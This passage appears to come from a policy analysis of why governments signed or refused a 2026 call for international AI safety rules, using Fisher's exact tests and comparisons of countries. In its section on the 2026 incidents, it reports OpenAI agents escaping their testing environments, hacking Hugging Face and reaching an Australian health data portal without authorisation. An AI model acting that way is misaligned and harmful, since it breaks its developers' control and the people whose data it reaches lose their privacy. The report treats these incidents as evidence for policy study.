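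The call stayed open for other leaders to endorse. The clearest sign of wider interest since then is that leaders from 31 countries joined an online discussion of the call on 28 October, according to Agerpres' *ForMin Neculaescu* (2026). At least 11 of those countries were not among the first signatories. Experts from interested countries will now discuss possible international mechanisms.

Romania was one of them. Its foreign ministry's statement on the meeting (Ministerul Afacerilor Externe, *Comunicat de presă*, 2026) supports common standards and mechanisms against misuse but does not mention mandatory testing or a new institution. Attendance should therefore not count as a signature, so the test uses the launch list.

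### Sorting the countries

Only about a tenth of the UN's 193 members signed, so the result depends heavily on which countries the signatories are compared with. The first comparison uses the 13 UN members profiled earlier and counts a country as a large holder if it hosts a leading frontier lab or controls a chokepoint. The simplest prediction is that large holders will refuse to sign and the others will sign. This is cruder than the earlier model, which expected chokepoint suppliers to support testing, but splitting 13 countries into six roles would leave too few in each.

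The table also shows whether each government joined the ten-country Seoul statement on AI safety science in May 2024, as a measure of belief from before the call.

| Country | Large holder | AI chips in public clouds, 2023 | Joined the Seoul science statement | Signed the call at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
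| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody fixed these classes before the list of signatories appeared, so the test only illustrates the method and is weaker than a forecast would have been.

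### Fisher's exact test

Counting the countries in each class gives a two-by-two table.

| | Signed | Did not sign | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holders | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Others | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The gap is large, but with 13 countries it could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least this unlikely if the six signatories were chosen at random. There are 1,716 ways to choose six countries from 13. In 133 of them, at most one large holder signs, as happened in reality. In another 43, five or six large holders sign, which is at least as unlikely a split in the other direction. Altogether, 176 of the 1,716 choices, or about 10%, give a split at least as unlikely as the real one.

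This proportion is the p-value. It measures how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this unusual, not the probability that holdings are irrelevant. By convention, researchers treat a result as statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so 0.10 is not significant.

The result also depends on a few debatable choices.

| Change to the test | Large holders that signed | Others that signed | p-value |
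|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 | 0.10 |
| Britain is not a large holder, because an American company owns Google DeepMind | 1 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 0.27 |
| Germany is a large holder, because ASML needs its optics and lasers | 2 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.29 |
| The United States and China are left out, because their known positions influenced the model | 1 of 4 | 5 of 7 | 0.24 |
| France counts as a signatory, because the European Commission signed | 1 of 6 | 6 of 7 | 0.03 |

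Only the last change makes the result significant, and it does so by moving one country. An analyst who wanted to prove that holdings matter could choose that version and reasonably defend the choice. Large holders signed less often in every version, but the evidence varies too much in strength to rely on.

### Adding the rest of the UN

The second comparison group is all 193 UN members. If the six countries above are the only large holders, the table becomes:

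| | Signed | Did not sign | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holders | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| All other UN members | 19 | 168 | 10% |

The large holders now have the higher signing rate. With a p-value of 0.49, this is not evidence that large holders are more likely to sign, and adding four more chokepoint countries that did not sign would erase the difference. But the pattern among the 13 has disappeared, because most of the added countries hold very little of the supply chain and almost none of them signed.

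The same pattern appears with a broader measure of holdings, AI chips in public clouds. The 2023 census found these chips in 30 places, all UN members except Taiwan. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had them and signed the call. The table counts only these four signatories as having chips, so the first number is a minimum.

| | Signed | Did not sign | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
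| AI chips in public clouds | At least 4 | At most 25 | At least 14% |
| No AI chips in public clouds | At most 16 | At least 148 | At most 10% |

With these numbers, the p-value is 0.51. If three more of the signatories had AI chips in 2023, the signing rates would be 24% for countries with chips and 8% for countries without them, and the p-value would fall to 0.016. Either way, countries with chips were at least as likely to sign as countries without them. That contradicts the idea that having compute makes a government avoid strict texts.

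A third group includes only countries that had AI chips, which excludes most of those with little to regulate. Eleven of the 13 profiled countries qualify. One of the six large holders among them signed, compared with three of the other five. The original pattern returns, but the evidence for it is even weaker (p = 0.24).

### Repeating the test with beliefs

Any measure of whether a country believes in catastrophic AI risk has to predate the call. One candidate is signing the 2023 Bletchley declaration, whose signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. All 13 profiled countries signed it, so it can't explain why only six of them signed the call, but it looks like a strong predictor among all UN members. The table again uses a minimum for the number of call signatories that had backed Bletchley, in this case seven, made up of those six and Ireland.

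| | Signed the call | Did not sign | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed Bletchley | At least 7 | At most 21 | At least 25% |
| Did not back Bletchley | At most 13 | At least 152 | At most 8% |

The p-value is 0.013 or lower. But every country at Bletchley backed the text, so the measure mainly shows which countries Britain invited, and Britain chose them partly based on their AI industries. The result may only reflect the same countries repeatedly taking part in talks about AI.

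The 13 split more evenly on the Seoul science statement, which eight joined and five did not. Three of the eight that joined signed the call, compared with three of the five that did not. If joining in Seoul is a sign of concern about frontier AI, the more concerned governments signed less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

Founding a safety institute is another possible measure, but it has a similar weakness, because it too depends partly on a country's AI industry.

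The next table combines the results. The first percentage in each cell is the signing rate among countries with the feature, and the second is the rate among those without it.

| Feature | 13 profiled countries | The 11 with AI chips | All 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holder | 17% and 71% (p = 0.10) | 17% and 60% (p = 0.24) | 17% and 10% (p = 0.49) |
| AI chips in public clouds | 36% and 100% (p = 0.19) | No comparison possible | At least 14%, at most 10% (p = 0.51 or lower) |
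| Backed Bletchley | No comparison possible | No comparison possible | At least 25%, at most 8% (p = 0.013 or lower) |
| Joined the Seoul science statement | 38% and 60% (p = 0.59) | 38% and 33% (p = 1) | At least 30%, at most 9% (p = 0.07 or lower) |

No result holds in every comparison group. Large holders signed at a lower rate in the groups of 13 and 11 countries, but not in the whole UN. The Bletchley result is the only significant one, and it appears only in the largest group, where it is most likely to reflect who was invited.

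### Which explanation made fewer mistakes

Another way to compare the two explanations is to count how many of the 13 countries each gets right. Under the holdings rule, large holders refuse and the others sign. That is correct for ten countries and wrong for the Netherlands, France and India. Under the belief rule, countries that joined the Seoul science statement sign and the others refuse. That is correct for only five, fewer than the seven an analyst would have got right by predicting that nobody would sign.

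Without the United States and China, the holdings rule gets eight of 11 right and the belief rule four. However, this is mostly evidence against a poor measure of belief. The United States joined the Seoul statement under President Biden, so the statement is not a reasonable measure of the Trump administration's beliefs in 2026. A better test would score each government's risk assessments from the months just before the call.

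For the United States, such evidence would point the other way. A week before the launch, President Trump said that the only control AI needs is a president with a high IQ, according to Agerpres' *Singurul control de care are nevoie inteligența artificială* (2026). An analyst who scored that remark as low concern would have correctly predicted the American refusal. But the remark is about control as well as danger, so it is an imperfect measure of belief.

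The earlier model also predicted that beliefs about the danger would matter more among large holders, because other countries lose little by signing, whatever they believe. The evidence from the 13 countries does not support this prediction.

| | Joined the Seoul science statement | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Large holders | 0 of 4 signed the call | 1 of 2 |
| Others | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Large holders that joined in Seoul signed the call less often than those that did not join, the opposite of what the prediction implies. But there are only six large holders, two of which did not join in Seoul, and one different decision in The Hague would have changed this result, so the prediction remains untested.

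### Why seven of the 13 did not sign

The two-by-two tables treat every missing signature as the same. The reasons behind them, where governments gave any, were very different.

The United States objected to the whole idea. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes Støre's account of what Trump tells him: "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Other leaders and their aides described Washington as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives American share prices and growth. If they are right, the United States objected for economic reasons. But these accounts come from governments on the other side of the argument, and Trump's own remark suggests that he also sees less need for control than they do.

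China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The signatories ask UN members to explore the new institution, so a preference for the UN does not explain why China did not sign. Beijing may have disliked the prospect of verification, or it may not have been invited to a project led by Western governments.

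Britain, France and Japan were promoting other plans. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement does not mention the September call. France had asked the UN Security Council to discuss AI, and President Macron was discussing regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, while Støre was recruiting signatories. Japan preferred to build on its own Hiroshima process.

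All three also signed the Paris call, which the Prime Minister of Canada and other governments published in November. That text is less strict, but their support for it suggests they probably didn't stay out in September because they opposed common safety rules. If they are counted as supporters, the signing rate is three in six among large holders and six in seven among the others (p = 0.27). Much of the original gap therefore came from countries that wanted to lead their own initiative.

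The best evidence of India's and South Korea's views on the call is what they told the UN the same week. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which conflicts with having a strong international institution. South Korea's speech gives little idea of its view.

### The large holder and the hosts that signed

The Netherlands signed, contrary to the simple holdings rule. The more detailed model predicts this correctly because the call does not affect Dutch export licences for ASML's machines. However, Japan and South Korea are also chokepoint suppliers without a leading lab, and neither signed, so the model got one of the three right.

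The model predicted that Singapore and the UAE, as compute hosts, would accept strict rules if their competitors had to follow the same ones. The call includes no such guarantee. They may have signed because it proposes testing by model developers, which are mostly foreign companies, and nothing specific for the countries that host the chips.

Germany's signature is harder to interpret. Germany hosts no leading lab, but it has a large industry that uses AI and companies that supply ASML. It signed the September call but was not on the list for the milder Paris call in November. Neither its place in the supply chain nor its beliefs are likely to have changed in seven weeks, so something else must have influenced at least one of the two decisions.

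### Who had the chance to sign

Støre recruited at least some of the signatories himself. He said he texted Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Zeff and colleagues describe the group as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers, although it also includes leaders from Africa, Asia and the Gulf. Nobody has published a list of the governments that received such a message.

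The location of the signatories suggests that personal contacts mattered. Excluding the two organisers, four of the six remaining Nordic and Baltic countries signed, compared with 14 of the other 185 UN members. The p-value is below 0.001, far lower than for any measure of holdings or belief. This is not a fair test, because the list of signatories suggested the grouping. Still, being a neighbour of Norway and Finland predicts signing better than any supply-chain measure does.

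If the organisers never invited most UN members, the 193-country comparison measures which countries they approached. The smaller groups are better for studying refusals, but they include only countries chosen for their importance to AI, and some of those may not have been invited either.

EU membership also complicates the test. Eight of the 27 members signed separately, and the Commission's president signed too. Some of the other 19 may have felt that her signature covered them. Counting all 27 as signatories would raise the total from 20 countries to 39. Fisher's test also assumes that countries decide independently, which is unrealistic for governments that coordinate their foreign policies every week.

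Wealth confounds both explanations, because rich countries are more likely to have AI chips, to have been at Bletchley, and to employ diplomats who follow AI. Kenya and Moldova signed, so wealth was not a requirement, but 20 signatories are too few to separate the effect of wealth from that of chip holdings. Researchers would need to compare countries with similar incomes but different holdings.

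The call's wording weakens the test further. The strictest request is only for governments to "explore" an institution, so even a large holder with modest concerns could sign and still decide later that the institution should not exist.

The attendance list for the October meeting would allow a better test. Every government on it had a chance to consider the call, and at least 11 of them had not signed at launch. If the organisers published the names, along with any invitations that governments declined, researchers could compare countries that had a real choice about signing. They could also measure each government's stance by what its experts propose for verification instead of by whether it signed.

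## The United States, China, Britain and Australia: comparing pairs and changes over time

The September call shows where governments stood on only one day, so it can't show what a government does when its view of the danger changes but its labs, factories and data centres stay the same. An analyst can study this by comparing two countries that are alike in one of these factors and different in the other, or one country before and after a change.

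John Stuart Mill described this logic in 1843 as the method of difference. If two cases match in everything except one factor, and their outcomes differ, that factor is at least part of the cause. No two governments match that closely, so the method is better at ruling out explanations than at proving them. If the United States reverses its position while keeping the same labs and chip designers, those assets alone did not cause the reversal. But a new president also brings new advisers, donors and priorities, and any of these could have caused it.

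The value of a country's holdings in a negotiation can change quickly, even though the holdings themselves change slowly. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, other governments had more reason to want a say over American AI, although no data centres had moved. An analyst who assumes that material stakes stayed constant should check for events like this as well as for new factories.

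| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2026 | Both host frontier labs and large cloud companies | Access to the best chips; stated beliefs; political system |
| United States, 2023 to 2026 | Leading labs, chip design, most AI compute | President; stated beliefs |
| Britain, 2023 to 2026 | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | Prime minister; plans for more compute |
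| Australia, before and after an AI incident | No leading lab or chokepoint | Direct experience of an incident |
| Britain and Australia, autumn 2026 | Both have signed texts on frontier AI risk since 2023 | Only Britain hosts a leading lab |

### Why the United States and China disagree

The United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, took opposite sides on global governance at the Security Council in September. They hold similar kinds of assets, but the United States has about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China does, and it can stop China from buying the best chips.

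That difference suggests one reading of their disagreement, which is that the United States has a lead to protect, while China hopes that shared rules will loosen the constraints on it. After the May summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China wanted to gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Before the leaders' September summit in Washington, Beijing was still criticising American export controls on chips and other inputs for holding back its companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine countries in November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated China's objection to "closed and exclusive" circles, China News Service reported.

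White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this has a strong reason to refuse inspections that would let foreign experts near its labs.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. The best evidence of what the Chinese government believes is the AI Safety Governance Framework, its official guidance for people who develop and use AI in China. The first edition, from September 2024, already said that future AI might escape human control. Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It revises the classification of risks and recommends technical countermeasures and governance measures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited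 to attend UN Security Council meeting*). The next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and gave equal weight to development and security.

Version 3.0 came out a week before the September call, so it barely meets the rule that evidence of belief must be older than the proposal, but the 2024 edition easily meets it. China scores medium for loss of control because the two documents describe it as a grave danger without calling it likely.

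The United States rates low on concern about the same danger, given President Trump's remarks that AI needs no control beyond a clever president. American officials sound more worried about misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks, and the June order on Anthropic's models cited national security. The American government worries more about who has the technology, while the Chinese government, at least on paper, worries more about whether anyone can control it.

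These beliefs suit each government's interests. If the danger is that the wrong people get powerful models, the remedy is to restrict exports, which protects the American lead. If the danger is that AI escapes human control everywhere, the remedy is common rules, which would give China a voice. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of interests from the effect of beliefs.

China's policy on open models is a reason to doubt that beliefs about safety fully explain its stance. Its ambassador encouraged open-source AI at the Security Council. Nobody can recall a model once a company has published it, so a government that put safety first would probably be more cautious. But open models help a challenger win users abroad.

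A third reading is that China is mainly seeking diplomatic credit. Supporting the UN commits China to little while the United States blocks anything binding, and it pleases the many countries that want a say in the rules. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. China has behaved somewhat similarly at the AI summits, signing the broad declarations but not the more specific texts.

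A constrained challenger would have the same record, since it also wants broad principles and resists inspection. But if Washington offered real relief from chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, a challenger would bargain over the terms, while a government that only wanted the credit would find a reason to decline. Nobody is known to have made such an offer.

Export controls have already been relaxed slightly, and China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. If the controls were China's main grievance, its tone should have softened a little, but it didn't. However, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's unchanged tone is therefore weak evidence that the controls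 are not its main grievance. The low demand also suggests that Washington may have less to offer in exchange for inspections than assumed in the model.

### The incident channel and the November round

The United States and China did agree in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their trade teams discussed AI just before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials talked about sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

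China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items. The two sides would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House, announcing the same deal, said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz also pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

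The deal scores 1 for strictness, leaning towards 2, because it provides for incident reports but not for common standards.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, described what Beijing might want next. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested three subjects: a shared definition of serious risk, rules for what to report and how quickly, and a bigger role for other countries. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report. Bessent's list was partly similar. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*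 (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares the plans with the outcome.

| Subject | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | Yuyuan Tantian hoped for a shared definition | Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they had not defined them |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, without thresholds | No mention in Xinhua's or AsiaOne's account |
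| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | No mention in Xinhua's or AsiaOne's account |
| Military decisions | Not on Yuyuan Tantian's list | Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans must always take part |

The American claims come from television interviews. Trump made his remark about guardrails to NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent described the understanding on military decisions to CNBC. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military decisions.

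The understanding on military decisions is also only partly new. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends this to all major military operations. Neither version limits what AI labs may build, but the extension would be a real advance if China confirmed it and "major" were defined.

The incident channel was still mostly an intention two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In October the Chinese foreign ministry had declined to give a date for the dialogue's first meeting and referred a reporter to "the competent department". The leaders' conversation may have been the promised November exchange,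 or officials may have planned to meet separately.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The meeting still went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter with the dispute over chips unresolved. China therefore kept talking about AI incidents without any relief from export controls. This doesn't contradict the prediction for a constrained challenger, which was about inspections, because warning a rival reveals much less than letting inspectors in.

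### Why large holders prefer bilateral terms

A deal between two countries can cover most of the frontier labs. In the material-stakes model, this makes r, the share of the risk that a rule removes, fairly high for so few participants. Both governments keep their export controls, and they give up less leverage than in a multilateral deal because no third party learns what either side knows and no majority can extend the rules later.

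In the model, a government can accept an incident channel and refuse mandatory testing with international verification without changing its mind about the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States puts the chance of grave harm at 2%, and that the harm would mean a loss of 1,000. Mandatory testing with international verification that removes a fifth of the risk is worth 4, so the United States refuses it if the drawbacks amount to 10. An incident channel might remove only a fiftieth of the risk, making it worth 0.4, but the United States still accepts it if the drawbacks amount to 0.2. The September deal is therefore no evidence that the administration had become more worried.

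China's position needs more explanation because China says the UN should be the main channel. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new mechanism reflected the narrow American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to the United States, Sputnik's Chinese service reported, but he did not say which mattered more.

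China can count on sympathy from many developing countries at the UN, and in bilateral talks the United States treats it as an equal. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the May summit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". China can pursue both UN and bilateral talks as long as neither requires it to open its data centres.

Safety could also be a reason to prefer bilateral talks. If an AI system got out of control, the government most able to misread the result as an attack would be the other large holder of compute, and a phone call between the two governments would help more than a resolution. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which suggests that they do fear accidental conflict.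 In the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last.

Fear of a misunderstanding doesn't explain why Washington rejects wider rules, since a government can have both a hotline and a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the multilateral treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons five years later. The treaty suited both because it preserved their lead. For the same reason, the two AI powers might one day support strict global rules for everybody else.

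### The United States under two presidents

The American reversal is the clearest in the whole record, and the country's holdings barely moved.

| Date | President | What the government did | Stated view of the danger | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Biden | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul; sponsored the first UN resolution on AI | Catastrophic harm is possible | Leading labs, chip design, most compute |
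| February 2025 | Trump | Refused the Paris statement | Too much "handwringing" about safety | The same |
| February 2026 | Trump | Voted against the UN panel; endorsed the New Delhi text | None given at the vote | The same |
| September 2026 | Trump | Rejected global governance; agreed on a channel with China | Little need for control | 78% of new compute in the first half of the year |
| November 2026 | Trump | Agreed with Xi on "minimum guardrails", by his own account | Some guardrails are good | The same, with tighter chip controls |

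Trump's inauguration came only three weeks before the Paris summit, so a change in compute holdings did not cause the refusal. The growing American share of compute might have made Washington more protective later, but it came too late to explain the decision in February 2025.

Domestic policy is better evidence of what the Trump administration believes about AI's dangers than Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, because it came first. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. This fits a low estimate of the danger, but he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, so the decision may reflect his view of Biden more than his view of AI.

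The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and talked to China about AI outside the UN both before and after the change of president. The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The US preference for dealing directly with Beijing therefore does not depend on who is president, and the country's place in the supply chain explains it better than one leader's beliefs do. US support for wider rules did change with the president. This distinction is useful for forecasting, but it rests on one country and one change of government.

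Trump's remarks also shifted in the autumn. In September he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" and was reluctant to accept new guardrails. Eight weeks later he thought it good to have a few. The United States had the same holdings and the same president on both dates. He may have become more worried, or he may have wanted a result to announce after his party lost the midterm elections. He still opposed strong regulation, and his position at the UN would still score 0. BigGo Finance reports that on the day he met Xi he also said he would not allow strong rules to "control and suppress" the technology.

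### Britain from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Britain's changes are smaller than America's and harder to explain.

| Date | Prime minister | What the government did | Stated view of the danger | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Hosted Bletchley | Catastrophic harm is possible | Google DeepMind |
| February 2025 | Keir Starmer | Refused the Paris statement | The text neglected national security | The same, with new plans for compute |
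| September 2026 | Andy Burnham | Backed global standards through the G20; did not sign the call | The AI executives' warnings "are right" | The same |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham | Signed the Paris call; proposed the Manchester Compact | AI may soon improve itself without human direction | The same |

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, so the change of party should have made Britain stricter. Seven months later, Starmer's government refused to sign a non-binding statement in Paris, and it had still not published a bill.

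British ministers were at least as concerned about misuse as before. They complained that the statement did too little on national security, and days after the summit they renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on weapons and cyberattacks. If beliefs about risk explained the refusal, their concern should have weakened, unless they refused because the text was too weak on security.

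Britain's ambitions for computing capacity had changed, though. In January 2025 Starmer adopted a plan to increase the state's AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to attract private data centres. A government courting investors has reason to avoid signing a text they might dislike. As with India at the UN, a profile of current holdings would miss this. The plan can't fully explain Britain's position, because France was courting the same investors and hosted the summit. Britain's relationship with Washington may also have influenced its decision.

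Burnham, also from Labour, moved Britain the other way. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

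The proposed compact scores 2 for strictness and would score 3 if the independent checks became compulsory tests. Britain scored 1 at the earlier summits, so its position has clearly moved, with the same party in power, the same American-owned lab and no new chokepoint.

Belief in the danger is a plausible cause, but Burnham announced the danger and the remedy in the same speech, so the speech can't be evidence for both. His foreign secretary endorsed the executives' warnings in September, ten weeks before the speech. That is better evidence, although Britain was already promoting G20 standards by September. Burnham will also chair the new Cabinet committee on AI, which suggests that he takes the issue seriously.

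Burnham has been more cautious at home. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that was worried about AI but feared losing its AI companies would choose this order, because common rules would bind its competitors too. A government that wanted to look active without passing a law would also choose it. If the G20 fails to agree and Britain then legislates alone, that would be strong evidence that the worry is real, because Britain would be restricting its own companies without common rules to bind their competitors.

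A G20 compact would cover most of the frontier labs because the group includes the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block any text it dislikes. Burnham will have to choose between a weak compact that the United States can accept and a stronger one without it.

### The incidents of 2026 as a shock to belief

An accident is the closest thing to an experiment on how beliefs affect a country's stance, because it can change ministers' minds within days while leaving every country's chips and labs where they were. In 1980s West Germany, damage to the forests changed minds about acid rain. The AI incidents of mid-2026 might have done the same for AI safety, so it matters whether a country's stance changed before or after them.

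| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian government health data portal |
| July | A group of OpenAI agents leaves its testing environments and hacks Hugging Face |
| 14 September | China releases version 3.0 of its safety framework |
| Some time in September | The Australian government learns of the June breach |
| 21 September | Australia appears among the first signatories of the call |
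| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses the breach; the United States rejects global governance at the Security Council |
| 25 September | The White House announces the incident channel with China |

Australians heard about the breach two days after the call was published with their country's name on it, so public anger can't explain the signature. The government may have known earlier. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. If officials knew before they agreed to sign, the breach could have persuaded them. Knowing the exact day OpenAI told them would largely settle this.

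Australia might have signed anyway. It had already backed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul statement on safety science and the Paris statement of 2025. It also has no leading lab to protect, and the model predicts that such a country will support mandatory testing whatever it believes. Australia was not close to refusing, so the effect of a shock to its beliefs should be harder to see than in a government that was.

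The breach has probably had more effect at home. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules. It can place that burden on OpenAI without hurting an Australian competitor, so its material interests also favour tougher rules.

The incident showed Australians that AI could act against its developer's wishes, which raises p in the model. It also showed them that a foreign company could take months to tell them about it, which raises A, the value of having a say. The two effects should lead to different demands. A government more afraid of loss of control will want testing for every frontier model and will spend more on its own evaluators. One that mainly resents being told late will ask for prompt notification, penalties and compensation.

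Britain and Australia are useful to compare because both have taken part in talks on frontier risk since Bletchley, but only Britain hosts a leading lab. In September Australia signed the stricter call and Britain did not, as the holdings explanation predicts. In November Britain signed the Paris call and Australia was not on the list, although the text covers loss-of-control incidents and Australia had just had one. Neither country's holdings changed in those seven weeks. Britain had its own initiative to promote in September, and Australia may not have been at the Paris meeting, which might help explain the reversal. Comparing the two countries on only one of these texts would be misleading.

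The United States is the harder test. Because OpenAI is American, Washington was best placed to see what OpenAI's agents had done and had the most authority over the company. Yet Washington rejected global governance at the Security Council on the day of the Australian disclosure. The incidents may have raised the administration's estimate of the danger, but not enough to change that position.

The summer's AI incidents may also have affected American policy towards China. They strengthened the case for a channel for reporting such incidents, and Bessent was pressing for one by the weekend of 19 September, after the attack on Hugging Face but before the Australian disclosure. A moderate shock would have this effect on a country with a lot of compute, because it would justify a measure that required little sacrifice but not one that required a lot. But the May summit had already produced new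 channels on other subjects, so the two governments might have added one for AI without any incident. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* already discussed AI safety that month, and described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

China had already warned about loss of control in its 2024 framework, two years before the incidents, and its position at the UN in September 2026 was much the same as before. Canada, however, went from stressing access in June to discussing a safety organisation in September. The incidents seem to have moved governments that were already inclined to act, but not to have changed the two largest compute holders' positions on global rules.

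The shock was also spread over several events. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Governments learned about them at different times, some perhaps in private. A proper before-and-after study would need the date each government was told, and a comparison country that heard the same news but had no breach of its own. New Zealand might be a suitable comparison for Australia.

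### When a new government reads the same interests differently

A serious objection to using elections in this way is that a new president who brings a new estimate of the danger may also judge differently what the same labs and chips are worth and how rules would affect them. If so, a reversal while the country's holdings stay the same does not show that beliefs about risk caused it.

Suppose that, in the model, two presidents both put the chance of grave harm at 6%, so that a rule is worth 12 to each. One expects the rule to set back American industry and influence by 10, and supports it. The other expects a loss of 20, and refuses. Their holdings and fears are identical, but an analyst who saw only the reversal would wrongly conclude that the second president was less afraid.

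This may well describe Trump. He has told Norway's prime minister that beating China is all that matters, and Vance's complaint in Paris was mainly about growth and foreign interference. Both men also play down the danger, so this case again fits both explanations. The American reversal is therefore strong evidence that holdings alone don't determine a government's stance, but only moderate evidence that beliefs about risk do.

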